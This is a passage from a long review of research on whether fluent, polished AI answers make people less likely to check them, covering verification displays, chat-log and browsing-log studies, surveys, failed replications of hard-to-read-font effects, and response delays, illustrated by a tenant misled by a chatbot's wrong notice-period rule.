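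The display was always right, as no real product would be, because the researchers gave a full score to every true passage and an empty one to the fabricated passage. They did this so that software errors would not affect the result. The experiment therefore shows that people will believe such a display. It provides no evidence that they thought harder about what they read, and they didn't need to, since they could rely on the score. One participant wrote of being "more inclined to believe" the passage with a measurement of claims verified. A display that gave a full score to a false passage might have been just as persuasive.

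Topic also varies with condition in this comparison. The one fabricated passage with the display was about matcha, while the true ones were about silk and quantum computing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a replication that tests every topic in every condition. They also describe the result as an upper bound on the display's effect.

A second part of the work shows how far a real display might fall short of that bound. The researchers built a working version and ran it on 200 answers from a small OpenAI model, 41 of which another model judged to be wrong. The score combined how well web search results supported each claim with how consistent the model's answers were when it was asked the same question five times. The combined score had an AUC of 0.535, barely better than chance. Web support alone scored 0.470, and consistency alone did best at 0.601.

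Web support did so badly partly because it is easy to find sources for popular misconceptions. If many pages give the 90-day rule without mentioning short fixed terms, a display that counts matching sources would mark the tenant's answer as well supported. Consistency would not help either if the model made the same mistake every time.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), a smaller experiment with the same built-in advantage, showed people pairs of answers to the same question. One answer drew on relevant sources and covered the topic well, and the other did not. Without notes, people trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. That rose to 165 when each answer came with a truthful note about its sources, its support or what it had left out. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the results depend heavily on a few individuals.

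The participants' written reasons are more useful here than the counts. People often wrote that they chose the weaker answer because it was clearer or because it told them what to do. One praised an answer for its "practical, named resources". The chatbot's offer to draft a letter would have appealed to the tenant for the same reason. But Łajewska and Balog did not vary clarity or practical advice, so their study can't show how much each mattered.

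### Experiments that come closer to ease itself

Stated confidence, length and reasons can all persuade a reader without making a text easier to read. A test of polish itself has to change how easy the text is to read, keep the content the same and ask people how easy they found it. A few experiments on AI text do one or two of these things, but none does all three.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports what happened when AI models passed a text about artificial sweeteners from one to the next. Readers rated the final version 0.5 to 1.0 points more credible than the original on a seven-point scale, whether the original was cautious or assertive. The experiment comes close to changing only the style, but the models also made cautious claims firmer as they polished the prose, so readers may have responded to the certainty. The changes had less effect on what people said they would do than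 on how credible they found the text.

In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), people did not rate easy-to-read translations higher than more faithful ones. The study had 306 people rate translations alongside the original text. A language model had written one version of each translation to be easy to read, and the researchers had revised the other to keep more of the original's content. People rated the faithful version higher for simple stories, and there was no reliable difference for difficult literary and philosophical prose.

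This is weak evidence against the idea that people mistake ease of reading for quality, at least when they can compare a text with its source. But Mao and colleagues did not separately measure the processes behind the ratings, and the two versions differed in content as well as style. They also concluded that people could not necessarily use the source to judge the output, even with it in view, which may matter more for checking. If the tenant had opened the legislation on notice periods and found it as dense as the philosophical prose, she might have been no better able to judge the chatbot's summary.

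Experiments can also change reading ease by accident. *Personalized to Persuade* set out to vary how warm the chatbot's answers were and how closely they fitted the user's situation. Both changes raised the reading ease scores, and the second also added 21 words to the average answer. If friendlier answers won more trust in such an experiment, reading ease might be part of the reason. Other studies of tone that did not measure reading ease probably have the same problem.

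In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited scientific abstracts that either a person or an AI had first written, and they were more confident in their edits when they began with the AI's version. Most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readable the editors found each abstract. This fits the idea that people feel more confident when text is easy to read, but the researchers did not vary readability, and feeling confident about an abstract may also lead someone to call it readable. The extra confidence made no detectable difference to whether reviewers accepted the abstracts.

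The clearest attempt to both change and measure ease of processing used video. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), a study of how well people recognise AI-generated video, showed some participants a clear version and others a version with reduced visual clarity. Reducing clarity made the video harder to process, lowering average ratings of processing fluency from 86.7 to 57.2. It also lowered credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7.

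But the loss of clarity also made people more likely to suspect that the video had been digitally altered. In the group that saw the less clear version, 126 of 171 people thought so, compared with 22 of 162 in the other group, and people who suspected an alteration tended to find the video less credible. The first group may have trusted the video less because it looked tampered with, rather than because it was hard to watch. A clumsy sentence in a chatbot's reply could likewise make the tenant trust the reply less because it looked like a malfunction, even if she had no trouble reading it.

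## What people check when AI output looks finished

In most of the experiments on wording and length, researchers asked people what they believed, so the results give little evidence of how often people check an answer before acting on it. Researchers have begun to study this by examining chat records and browsing logs and by asking people about their habits.

### Chats that produce a document or a program

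The figures that the press picked up come from the *AI Fluency Index*, which Anthropic (2026), the maker of the chatbot Claude, published in February. The index starts from 24 behaviours that two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, identified with Anthropic as signs of using AI well. Only 11 of them are visible in a chat. The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each of the 11 was present or absent in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January. A user who queried one date and a user who queried every claim would therefore both count once for checking facts.

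In 1,209 of the conversations (12.3%), Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more direction but evaluated less.

| Behaviour | Artifact conversations compared with the rest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Providing examples | +13.4 |
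| Iterating on earlier replies | +9.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Asking the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

The tenant's letter to her landlord would probably count as an artifact. She might tell the chatbot to keep it to one page, then to sound firmer, then to add her address. The classifier would label her as a user who knows what she wants and refines the result, though none of her requests would concern the number 90.

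How much a 3.1-point drop matters depends on the starting rate. If users questioned the model's reasoning in 6% of the other conversations, the drop would cut that rate by about half, but if they did so in 30%, it would cut it by only about a tenth. ThePrint, an Indian news site, mistook the drop for the rate itself and told readers that only 3.1% of users are likely to question what the AI produces. Whatever the starting rate, the drops are unlikely to be due to chance, because even the smallest is at least twice the standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce in samples this large.

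Users who built on Claude's earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't, and four times as likely to point out missing context. This is probably partly because longer conversations have more messages in which a question could appear. The pattern in artifact conversations is surprising because users built on earlier replies more often in them, which alone would lead us to expect more questioning.

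Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished when it looks finished, but it also gives two other explanations. People may care less about factual precision when designing a web page than when writing a legal analysis, or they may check the artifact elsewhere, such as by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The last explanation is strong for code, because running a program tests it far better than asking the chatbot to explain itself. A programmer who writes "the button does nothing" has clearly tested the output, though the classifier might not count that as checking a fact.

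The figures can't separate these explanations because they classify output by type, not by polish. The ordinary replies in the comparison group came from the same family of models and were presumably just as grammatical and confident. The artifact category includes rough scripts but excludes neatly formatted answers, such as one about notice periods. Some coverage ignored this distinction, including The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*.

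The index also includes only conversations with several exchanges, because Anthropic left out shorter ones. It therefore misses the readers one would worry about most, who asked one question, found the answer convincing and closed the window.

### A log of the pages people opened

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened, so the researchers could see checks made outside the chat. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 gave an answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, and the rest saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could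 message the chatbot, press a web search button or use any other source, and earned £0.10 for each correct answer.

Most people either checked every time or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for some questions. People were no more likely to open such a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = .92), and the warm style made no detectable difference (p = .50).

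Trust in chatbots predicted checking. In the statistical model, someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 93% lower odds of opening a page than an otherwise identical person with average trust. People with more trust were more likely to ask the chatbot itself a question, which is usually a weaker check. But trust explained only part of the differences between people. On the model's scale, the remaining differences had a standard deviation of 5.33, about twice the effect of trust (2.72).

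Yazan and colleagues describe this as trust that people brought to the task, but they measured it afterward. People who had opened a page and found that the chatbot was wrong had good reason to trust chatbots less by then. Checking may therefore have lowered trust, as well as low trust leading people to check. The average trust rating of 3.43 out of 7 is unsurprising from people who had just used a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

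The chatbot's warmth affected what people concluded but not whether they looked anything up. It roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = .03), enough to move someone from an even chance of agreeing to about two in three. Yazan and colleagues stress wrong answers because the effect on right ones just missed statistical significance (p = .057). But the two estimates were almost the same size (0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones, on the model's scale), so the warm chatbot may have made people agree more often whether the answer was right or wrong.

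Warmth is also a poor proxy for polish, because emojis and enthusiasm make a reply friendlier without making it look more finished. Of the seven participants who mentioned the chatbot's tone, four saw it as a fault.

Checking did not help people much. The number of ordinary web pages they opened had no detectable relation to their accuracy (p = .66), perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. For the mirror question, many pages name Asian elephants, because a 2006 study of elephants became more famous than the 2001 study of dolphins. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted them more than usual, so they may have been more accurate anyway. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened came from the chatbot's own links.

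This experiment probably overstates how often people check. Each question had a search button beside it, participants knew the extension was recording them, and most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install it. All six questions were hard trivia with the same tiny reward, so someone who looks things up only when a question is difficult or important would have had about the same reason to check each one. The results are good evidence that neither a warm tone nor a wrong answer affects checking by itself, but the experiment didn't vary polish or stakes.

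### What people say they do

Surveys cover ordinary use, but they depend on people describing their habits accurately. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in a sample that matched the United States population (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three quarters said they check its output at least some of the time.

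Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, open questions about ChatGPT. Of those who used such tools, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% selectively, and 11% never. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of users reported comparing AI output with outside sources. But Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

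These figures differ partly because the questions did. "At least some of the time" includes someone who checked only once. Self-reports are also unreliable, and some of Ryser's respondents who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically.

Yazan and colleagues' study gives a similar hint that people may describe as a judgment something they mostly do by habit. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, but in the log, only 54 people opened ordinary web pages for some questions and not for others. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, since a person's conditions might have applied to all six questions.

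The reasons people give for checking are more useful than the percentages. One of Ryser's respondents was more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. This is close to the checking formula, in which a check is worth more when an error would cause a greater loss or when the reader estimates a higher error rate. Another respondent verified answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me". Polish could lead people who follow a rule like that to skip checks they need. The tenant would not have checked her reply under this rule, because it was clear and nothing in it seemed wrong to her.

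Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. If confidence in the AI means expecting few errors, the first result is what the fourth link in the argument about polish predicts. But a worker may be confident because a tool has worked well for her for months, in which case thinking less about its output could be sensible. The study did not measure how polished the output was or how often it was wrong.

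They also found that AI shifts people's thinking towards verifying information, fitting the AI's responses into the work and overseeing the task. A worker might therefore think less in total but spend a larger share of that thinking on checks.

People who doubt AI output seem to check it more often. In *Alignment Debt*, 91.5% of users who had trouble with the reliability of AI output said they verified it, compared with 80.8% of the others, a real but modest difference. Users with poor internet connections checked slightly less often, perhaps because checking also requires a connection, but that difference was not statistically significant.

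People who find checking too much work may use AI less, a response the formula leaves out. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes long-term users who assume that output is wrong until they have checked it, including one who compares answers from several models side by side. Some had cut back on AI even for tasks it could do, because verifying its work took too much effort. Using it less also gave them fewer chances to accept an error. The tenant had the same option, since she could have called the advice service first.

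### Doubting, checking and relying

Three tenants could receive the same reply and send the letter for different reasons. The first suspects that the rule has exceptions but is too busy packing to check. The second opens the government's page, reads the general 90-day rule and stops before the exception for short fixed terms. The third never doubts the reply. A researcher who records only the outcome would count three cases of overreliance, but polish could have prevented doubt only in the third. The first tenant needs a quicker way to check, and the second needs a page that puts the exception next to the rule.

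*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* covers 18 studies of people using AI to reach some goal. All 18 examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine scepticism, which means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. None examines all three. Many researchers design a warning or a highlight to make people suspicious, then record only whether they accepted the wrong answer, so readers have to guess whether people became suspicious or checked the answer.

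A review describes an experiment in which researchers tried to discredit AI as a source before people read AI-written misinformation. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false claims influenced them about as much as they would have otherwise.

The review also distinguishes two reasons people doubt an answer. Something in it may look wrong, such as a contradiction, or they may know that answers of this kind are often wrong. Polish can hide only the first kind of warning. For example, a tenant who has learned that legal deadlines often have exceptions could doubt even a polished reply about one. We don't know whether such knowledge makes people check, because none of the 18 studies compared a risky subject with a safer one.

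### The missing estimate

No published experiment appears to have varied the polish of an answer, measured readers' estimates of the error rate or what they expected to gain from checking, and recorded whether they checked. Several have done some of these steps.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested a related question, how showing an AI's uncertainty affects checking. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, highlighting on the uncertain words, or no uncertainty information. Those who saw scores for each step were less confident in their own answers but made fewer web searches and opened fewer links. If lower confidence meant a higher estimated error rate, the checking formula would predict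 more checks. Perhaps the scores made people feel that somebody had already checked the answer, but this is only a guess, because confidence in one's own answer isn't the same as an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong.

Among studies that logged checking, the closest measure to an estimated error rate is a rating that Yazan and colleagues collected. After each question, participants rated from one to seven how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. People who gave higher ratings were much less likely to agree with the chatbot and more likely to open an ordinary web page, with about 50% higher odds for each standard deviation increase in the rating. But they gave the rating after they had finished looking, so a page that contradicted the chatbot could have raised it. The rating is also not a probability, so it can't be multiplied by the harm a wrong letter would cause.

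*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports a pilot study relevant to the chance that a check would find an error. For simple problems, all the participants thought they could find the solution themselves, but only 86.4% felt able to verify it.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What readers judged | What the researchers recorded people doing |
|---|---|---|---|
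| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and stated confidence | Probability that each answer was right | No outside checks, since people could read only the answer |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanations and links | Confidence in their own answer | Opening links |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warmth | Difficulty for the chatbot, rated afterwards | Opening pages and messaging the chatbot |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Display of uncertainty | Confidence in their own answer | Searching and opening links |

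An experiment that combined these parts would use two versions of each answer, one polished and one clumsy, with the same claims and about the same length. A separate group would rate how easy each version was to read, so that the question did not draw the main participants' attention to style. The main participants would see a mixture of right and wrong answers in both versions. Before they could check an answer, half of them would estimate the probability that it was wrong, and they would earn more for more accurate estimates. The other half would not be asked for estimates, to test whether the question itself raises doubts that lead people to check more.

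Researchers can measure how much people value checking an answer by asking what they would pay to do it. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs a participant $4 and pressing a button reveals the right one with almost no effort. Each participant states the most she would pay to press the button. The computer then draws a random price, and she buys the check at that price if it is no higher than her limit, so she gains nothing by misstating what the check is worth to her. Someone who thinks the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong should pay up to 40 cents, and someone who thinks the chance is 5% should pay up to 20. People who dislike risk will pay more, but they should do so whether the answer is polished or clumsy. If people would pay 40 cents to check a clumsy version and only 20 to check a polished one, polish has halved the value they see in a check.

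That would not show that people's estimates of the error rate caused the difference in checking. To test this, the researchers could tell some participants that the chatbot gets one in ten of these questions wrong, and that its clumsy answers are wrong as often as its polished ones. If these participants still checked the polished answers less, polish would have to be affecting checking in some other way, for example by making people less inclined to think. If the difference disappeared, the estimated error rate would be the likely cause.

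A last phase should remove the button and record what people do with an ordinary browser, since a one-click check is much easier than a phone call. Habit will make any effect hard to see there. If only about a quarter of people vary their checking from one question to the next, as in Yazan and colleagues' log, then even a 20-point fall in how often those people check would lower the overall average by only about five points. Each participant would need to answer many questions in both versions, and some questions would need to matter to them more than ten pence.

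## Hard-to-read fonts and the failure to replicate their benefit

If easy reading discourages people from thinking, hard reading might encourage it. Psychologists tested this idea on printed puzzles, and advice based on one striking early result still circulates. In 2025, a *Harvard Business Review* article suggested that designers of an AI transcription tool might show words in a harder-to-read font so that people would read more closely and correct more errors. *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) traces the claim, through a review article, to a 2007 experiment with 40 participants. Researchers have since tested thousands more people without finding the benefit.

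### The bat and the ball

The 2007 experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short maths problems that Shane Frederick published in 2005 to measure how inclined people are to reflect. Each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but as Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) show, the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

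In another problem, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, though people are tempted to say 100. In the last problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake on day 47, though many people say day 24.

People who think the test is difficult tend to score higher on it. Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007), in *Overcoming Intuition*, reasoned that hard-to-read print might make the problems seem difficult, and so make people think longer. They recruited 40 students at Princeton's campus centre and gave half of them the test in clear black type and half in smaller, very pale grey italics. Of the students who read the grey italics, 65% solved all three problems, compared with 10% of those who read the black type.

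In the paper's three other experiments, hard-to-read lettering made people rely less on superficial features of a persuasive message, furrowing their brows made them rely less on rules of thumb, and faint type improved their judgments of logical arguments. Alter and his co-authors concluded that a feeling of difficulty acts as an alarm that starts analytic thinking. The persuasion experiment is the most relevant to polish, but later researchers mostly repeated the maths and logic experiments.

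### Sixteen attempts to repeat it

By 2015, more than 130 academic articles and at least three bestselling books, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, had cited the maths result. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined the original data with every publishable replication attempt they knew of. Thompson and colleagues had made three of these attempts, and Meyer's group made the other 13.

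| Who took the test | People | Problems solved, normal type | Problems solved, hard type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton students (the original) | 40 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| Yale students (four studies) | 623 | 2.16 | 2.09 |
| Online workers (one study) | 5,191 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Everyone (17 studies) | 7,367 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

The 95% confidence interval for the whole set runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved with hard type to 0.05 more. Online workers make up 70% of the participants, but the result does not depend on them. In the other 16 studies combined, people solved an average of 1.57 problems with normal type and 1.53 with hard type. The hard-type group did slightly worse in ten of the 17 studies and significantly better only in the original study. The results varied between studies about as much as chance would produce if the font had the same effect, or none, in all of them.

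The later fonts seem to have been hard enough to read. The online workers rated them 3.7 out of 5 for difficulty and the normal type 1.8, while the original hard and normal fonts were rated 3.1 and 1.5. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2021) later updated the analysis to 18 studies and estimated the effect at −0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03.

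Meyer and colleagues also traced the Princeton result to one question. The two groups did about equally well on the bat-and-ball and lily-pad problems, but 16 of 20 students solved the widgets problem in hard-to-read type and only 4 of 20 in normal type. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the normal-type group had done so too, the difference between the groups would have been well within the range of chance (p = .36). So the hard-to-read type probably didn't raise anyone's score, and the difference arose because the normal-type group did unusually badly on the widgets problem.

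If half of all students can solve a problem, a random group of 20 will contain four or fewer solvers only about once in 170 tries. But psychologists run many experiments of this size, and the striking results are the ones that people publish and put in books. Small experiments also exaggerate effects. With 20 people in each group and scores this varied, the averages had to differ by about half a problem to be statistically significant. If hard-to-read type really helped by a tenth of a problem, an experiment this small could have detected the benefit only by overstating it about fivefold.

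Chance can also produce an effect in the opposite direction. One of Meyer's studies tested residents of New Haven, Connecticut. Among the 62 who had not seen the problems before, those given normal type solved 0.41 problems on average and those given hard-to-read type solved 0.04, a significant difference (p = .03). If this had been the first experiment, psychologists might have concluded that faint print makes people reason worse.

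### Logic and trick questions

The evidence on logical arguments was weaker from the start. Meyer and colleagues note that the 2007 paper reported results for two arguments and left out four comparable ones that did not show the effect, on the grounds that nearly everyone or almost no one got them right. Only one of five later attempts to repeat the finding succeeded.

One of the failed replications showed the reverse effect. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, had 76 psychology students judge whether 64 conclusions followed from the statements above them. Half the conclusions were believable and half were not, because people tend to accept an argument when they find its conclusion believable. For example, "all tenants are adults, and some adults own houses, so some tenants own houses" sounds fine, and the conclusion may be true, but it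 does not follow.

Half the students read the arguments in bold black type and the other half in a light grey script. Sensitivity, which is zero when people cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones, was 0.92 with the clear type and 0.51 with the hard-to-read type. These values correspond to AUCs of about 0.74 and 0.64. The Bayes factor was 3.3 in favour of a difference, which is moderate evidence from a fairly small sample.

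In a study reported in a poster abstract, *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right (Answer)*, Heydari, Douglass and colleagues (2020) gave people maths problems whose wording did not fit the calculation. They expected a hard-to-read font to help people notice the mismatch, but it made the awkward wording hurt performance more.

Noticing an error in a question is closer to what the tenant needed to do. If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many will answer two, although the Ark was Noah's. Song and Schwarz reported in 2008 that hard-to-read type helped people notice the error, but Meyer and Frederick found no such benefit when they tried it. They did find that fonts affected people's bets on football games, as an earlier study had reported, but the effect was tiny and disappeared when they phrased the question differently.

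Ball, Threadgold and colleagues (2018), in *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?*, reviewed studies that did and did not find a benefit from hard-to-read fonts, and judged that the evidence undermines the idea of a general benefit. They suspected that these fonts help only under certain conditions, such as when something else is competing for the reader's attention. Earlier studies had found that hard-to-read fonts protected proofreaders from background speech, which usually makes them miss errors of meaning.

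To test this, Ball and colleagues gave 64 people word puzzles, such as finding the one word that goes with "dress", "dial" and "flower" ("sun"). Each person worked for two minutes in quiet and two minutes with a story playing through headphones. In quiet, the font made no difference (p = .96). With the story playing, people solved more puzzles in hard-to-read type, but the result was borderline (p = .05), and the test of whether the font mattered more in noise than in quiet was not significant (p = .09). This is thin evidence that hard-to-read type might help someone reading in a noisy place, and the result in quiet suggests that it wouldn't help in a quiet one.

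### Learning and memory

Hard-to-read type might still help people remember what they read. Educational psychologists use the term "desirable difficulty" for an obstacle that slows study but improves later recall, such as leaving a gap between study sessions. Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan reported in 2011 that people remembered more of a short lesson printed in a hard-to-read font, and that high-school students whose course materials used such fonts did better in their assessments.

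Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015), in *Fortune is fickle*, noticed that the hard fonts in those experiments were also unusual, so students may have paid more attention because the pages looked odd. Their own experiments found no benefit. Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018), in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, then combined 39 experiments and estimated that the average effect on memory was trivially small and possibly zero. *Null and Void?*, a 2021 critique, found errors in how Xie's team had coded studies and reported effect sizes, so their exact figure deserves some caution.

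Later tests of a single font support their conclusion, however. In 2018 a team of psychologists, marketing academics and designers released Sans Forgetica, a back-slanted typeface with gaps in its letters, and claimed that it improved memory. They had chosen it after a laboratory test in which students remembered 69% of word pairs in that font and 68% in an ordinary one. In a second study, with 303 students, recall of information from a text was 57% in Sans Forgetica and 50% in Arial. The team never published either study in a peer-reviewed journal.

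Taylor, Sanson and colleagues (2020), in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, tried to reproduce the claimed memory benefit of Sans Forgetica in four experiments with 882 people. Readers found the font harder to read than Arial. But when word pairs appeared for a tenth of a second, people remembered 40% of those in Sans Forgetica and 51% of those in Arial. When they read longer passages at their own pace, they did about equally well on factual questions (75% and 73%) and on questions about concepts (38% and 37%).

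Hard-to-read fonts can even cause false memories. *Disfluent presentations lead to the creation of more false memories* (Sanchez and Naylor, 2018) tested 51 students on six lists of related words, such as "nurse", "hospital" and "patient", each missing an obvious related word ("doctor"). Students who saw the lists in a hard-to-read font wrongly recalled the missing word for 1.7 of the six lists on average, compared with 0.8 for the others. They remembered no more of the words actually on the lists. With so few students, the size of the difference is uncertain.

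A font that improved memory would not have helped the tenant much, because she would have been remembering the wrong number of days.

### Why hard type does not make people reason better

Perhaps hard-to-read fonts never improved reasoning, and the Princeton result was a fluke. If so, scores should differ between fonts only by chance, whoever takes the test, and the pooled data fit this very well.

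People may still notice a hard-to-read font even if it doesn't improve their answers. In the four studies that timed people, those given the hard-to-read font took about 53 seconds over the three problems, compared with 50 for the others. The extra three seconds may be slower reading, or time spent puzzling over the pale grey print. Juan Guevara Pinto, one of Meyer's co-authors, measured pupil size as a sign of mental effort and found no difference between the fonts.

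Hard-to-read fonts can also make people less confident without making them more accurate. Students who read Sanchez and Naylor's lists in the hard font rated the recall task as more difficult than other students did (6.4 out of 10 against 5.4), but remembered about as many words. Thompson and colleagues, however, found no drop in confidence among people solving reasoning problems. None of these experiments recorded whether unsure readers looked for help. A reader who doubts she has understood a faint sentence might phone an adviser instead of thinking harder, and a score on three puzzles would not show that.

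Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley responded to the failed replications by proposing that hard-to-read fonts help only able people, because extra thought doesn't help someone who can't solve the problem. Thompson and colleagues had seen signs of this in their sample from a prestigious university, where hard-to-read fonts raised scores only for students with high admissions-test results.

If hard-to-read type helped only strong solvers, students at selective universities should benefit from it, but the Yale students did slightly worse with it. The benefit should also grow with ability, but it did not among more than 5,000 people who completed part of a standard intelligence test. Hard-to-read type should spread the scores out, because strong solvers would improve and weak ones would not, but the variance was nearly the same in both groups (1.45 and 1.44).

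Meyer and colleagues also ran a more direct test. After 5,325 people had finished the problems, the researchers told them that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With this hint, 2,145 people solved all three, so they had the ability. Before the hint, they had averaged 2.46 correct answers with normal type and 2.45 with hard-to-read type. Four of the researchers who had suggested the link with ability in 2013, including Valerie Thompson, co-authored this analysis.

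In Sirota and colleagues' first experiment, with 310 people, hard-to-read type did not help at any level of skill with numbers, nor did it help with trick questions that need no maths. In the second, they told people to pay attention to the trick questions and reflect on them, and many more people got them right. So people could have solved more of these questions by thinking harder, but hard-to-read type did not prompt them to do so. Its failure to help is therefore difficult to explain by a lack of ability or a lack of room for improvement.

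Trippas and colleagues suggest that hard-to-read type, which was supposed to make readers think more carefully, instead leaves them less capacity to judge whether a claim is right. If so, it should lower scores, especially on demanding tasks. Scores did fall in their own experiment and in the one by Heydari and colleagues. Hard type made no difference on the Cognitive Reflection Test, perhaps because each problem is only a few short sentences long, whereas judging a logical argument means holding several statements in mind at once. But that explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and the evidence that hard type does harm comes from samples almost as small as the one behind the 2007 finding that failed to replicate.

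Overall, the data suggest that hard-to-read fonts do not make people question their answers. It is less certain whether they also make people worse at reasoning, but the loss Trippas and colleagues measured was no smaller among abler students. Sensitivity fell from 1.35 to 0.81 in the abler half and from 0.60 to 0.21 in the other half.

With clear type, the abler students judged arguments more accurately when the conclusion was unbelievable (1.48) than when it was believable (1.00), presumably because a conclusion that seemed wrong made them look harder at the reasoning. With hard-to-read type, that difference almost disappeared (0.76 and 0.74). This half of the sample had only about 35 students, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds up, faint print would be a poor way to protect the tenant's neighbour, who remembers her own 60-day notice and whose best defence against the 90-day rule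 is her suspicion that it's wrong.

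## Making AI output less smooth so that people think

Besides making the text harder to read, a chatbot's designer can make people wait for a reply, have the chatbot sound less sure, leave the reply unfinished or require some effort before showing it. Researchers who study how people use computers call such deliberate obstacles friction. Designers have often used friction to interrupt people scrolling through social media, where it succeeds if they put the phone down. Friction in a chatbot is harder to get right, because people need to keep using the answers and use them better.

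The goal of making AI output less smooth is to help people catch more wrong answers without rejecting right ones. A renter who became suspicious of everything a chatbot told her would reject the false 90-day rule, but she would also ignore the correct sentences around it. Some obstacles may annoy her without changing which answers she accepts. Researchers usually measure annoyance, but they often don't measure whether people caught any mistakes.

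### Waiting for an answer

An early experiment on waiting found that people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when it was slow (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*). People can interpret a pause in more ways when it comes from a chatbot. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*) asked 240 people in the United States to do three short tasks with GPT-4o, such as writing a slogan or improving an email to a friend. The first word of each reply appeared after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the person's group, and the rest followed at the same speed for everyone.

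The delay did not detectably change how many messages people sent, how often they copied text or how hard they found the work. But it raised their ratings of the replies' thoughtfulness, from 5.76 out of 7 after a two-second wait to 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after twenty. They also found the replies more useful after nine seconds than after two, while their trust in the information stayed about the same.

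A wait made replies from the same model seem more carefully considered. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and described its effect, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they had used the time themselves, for example to reread the instructions. Some people sent fewer, fuller messages or double-checked the output, but this was uncommon.

It is reasonable to read a pause this way. Some services offer a quick model and a slower one that reasons at length for greater accuracy, so a real delay can indicate a better answer. But the researchers' delay was artificial, and a designer who added one to make the tenant think might instead convince her that the chatbot had consulted the legislation. The tasks had no wrong answers to catch, so we don't know whether the people who waited longer would have caught more errors.

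Waiting may help only if people spend the time thinking. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the effects of waiting and thinking in an experiment with 398 people. Participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week, using four short summaries of evidence. Some wrote without AI, and others had a chatbot that would write for them from the start. People in the "engage-to-unlock" group began with a version that gave guidance but would not write for them. They got the writing version once their draft stated a position and gave at least one argument for it.

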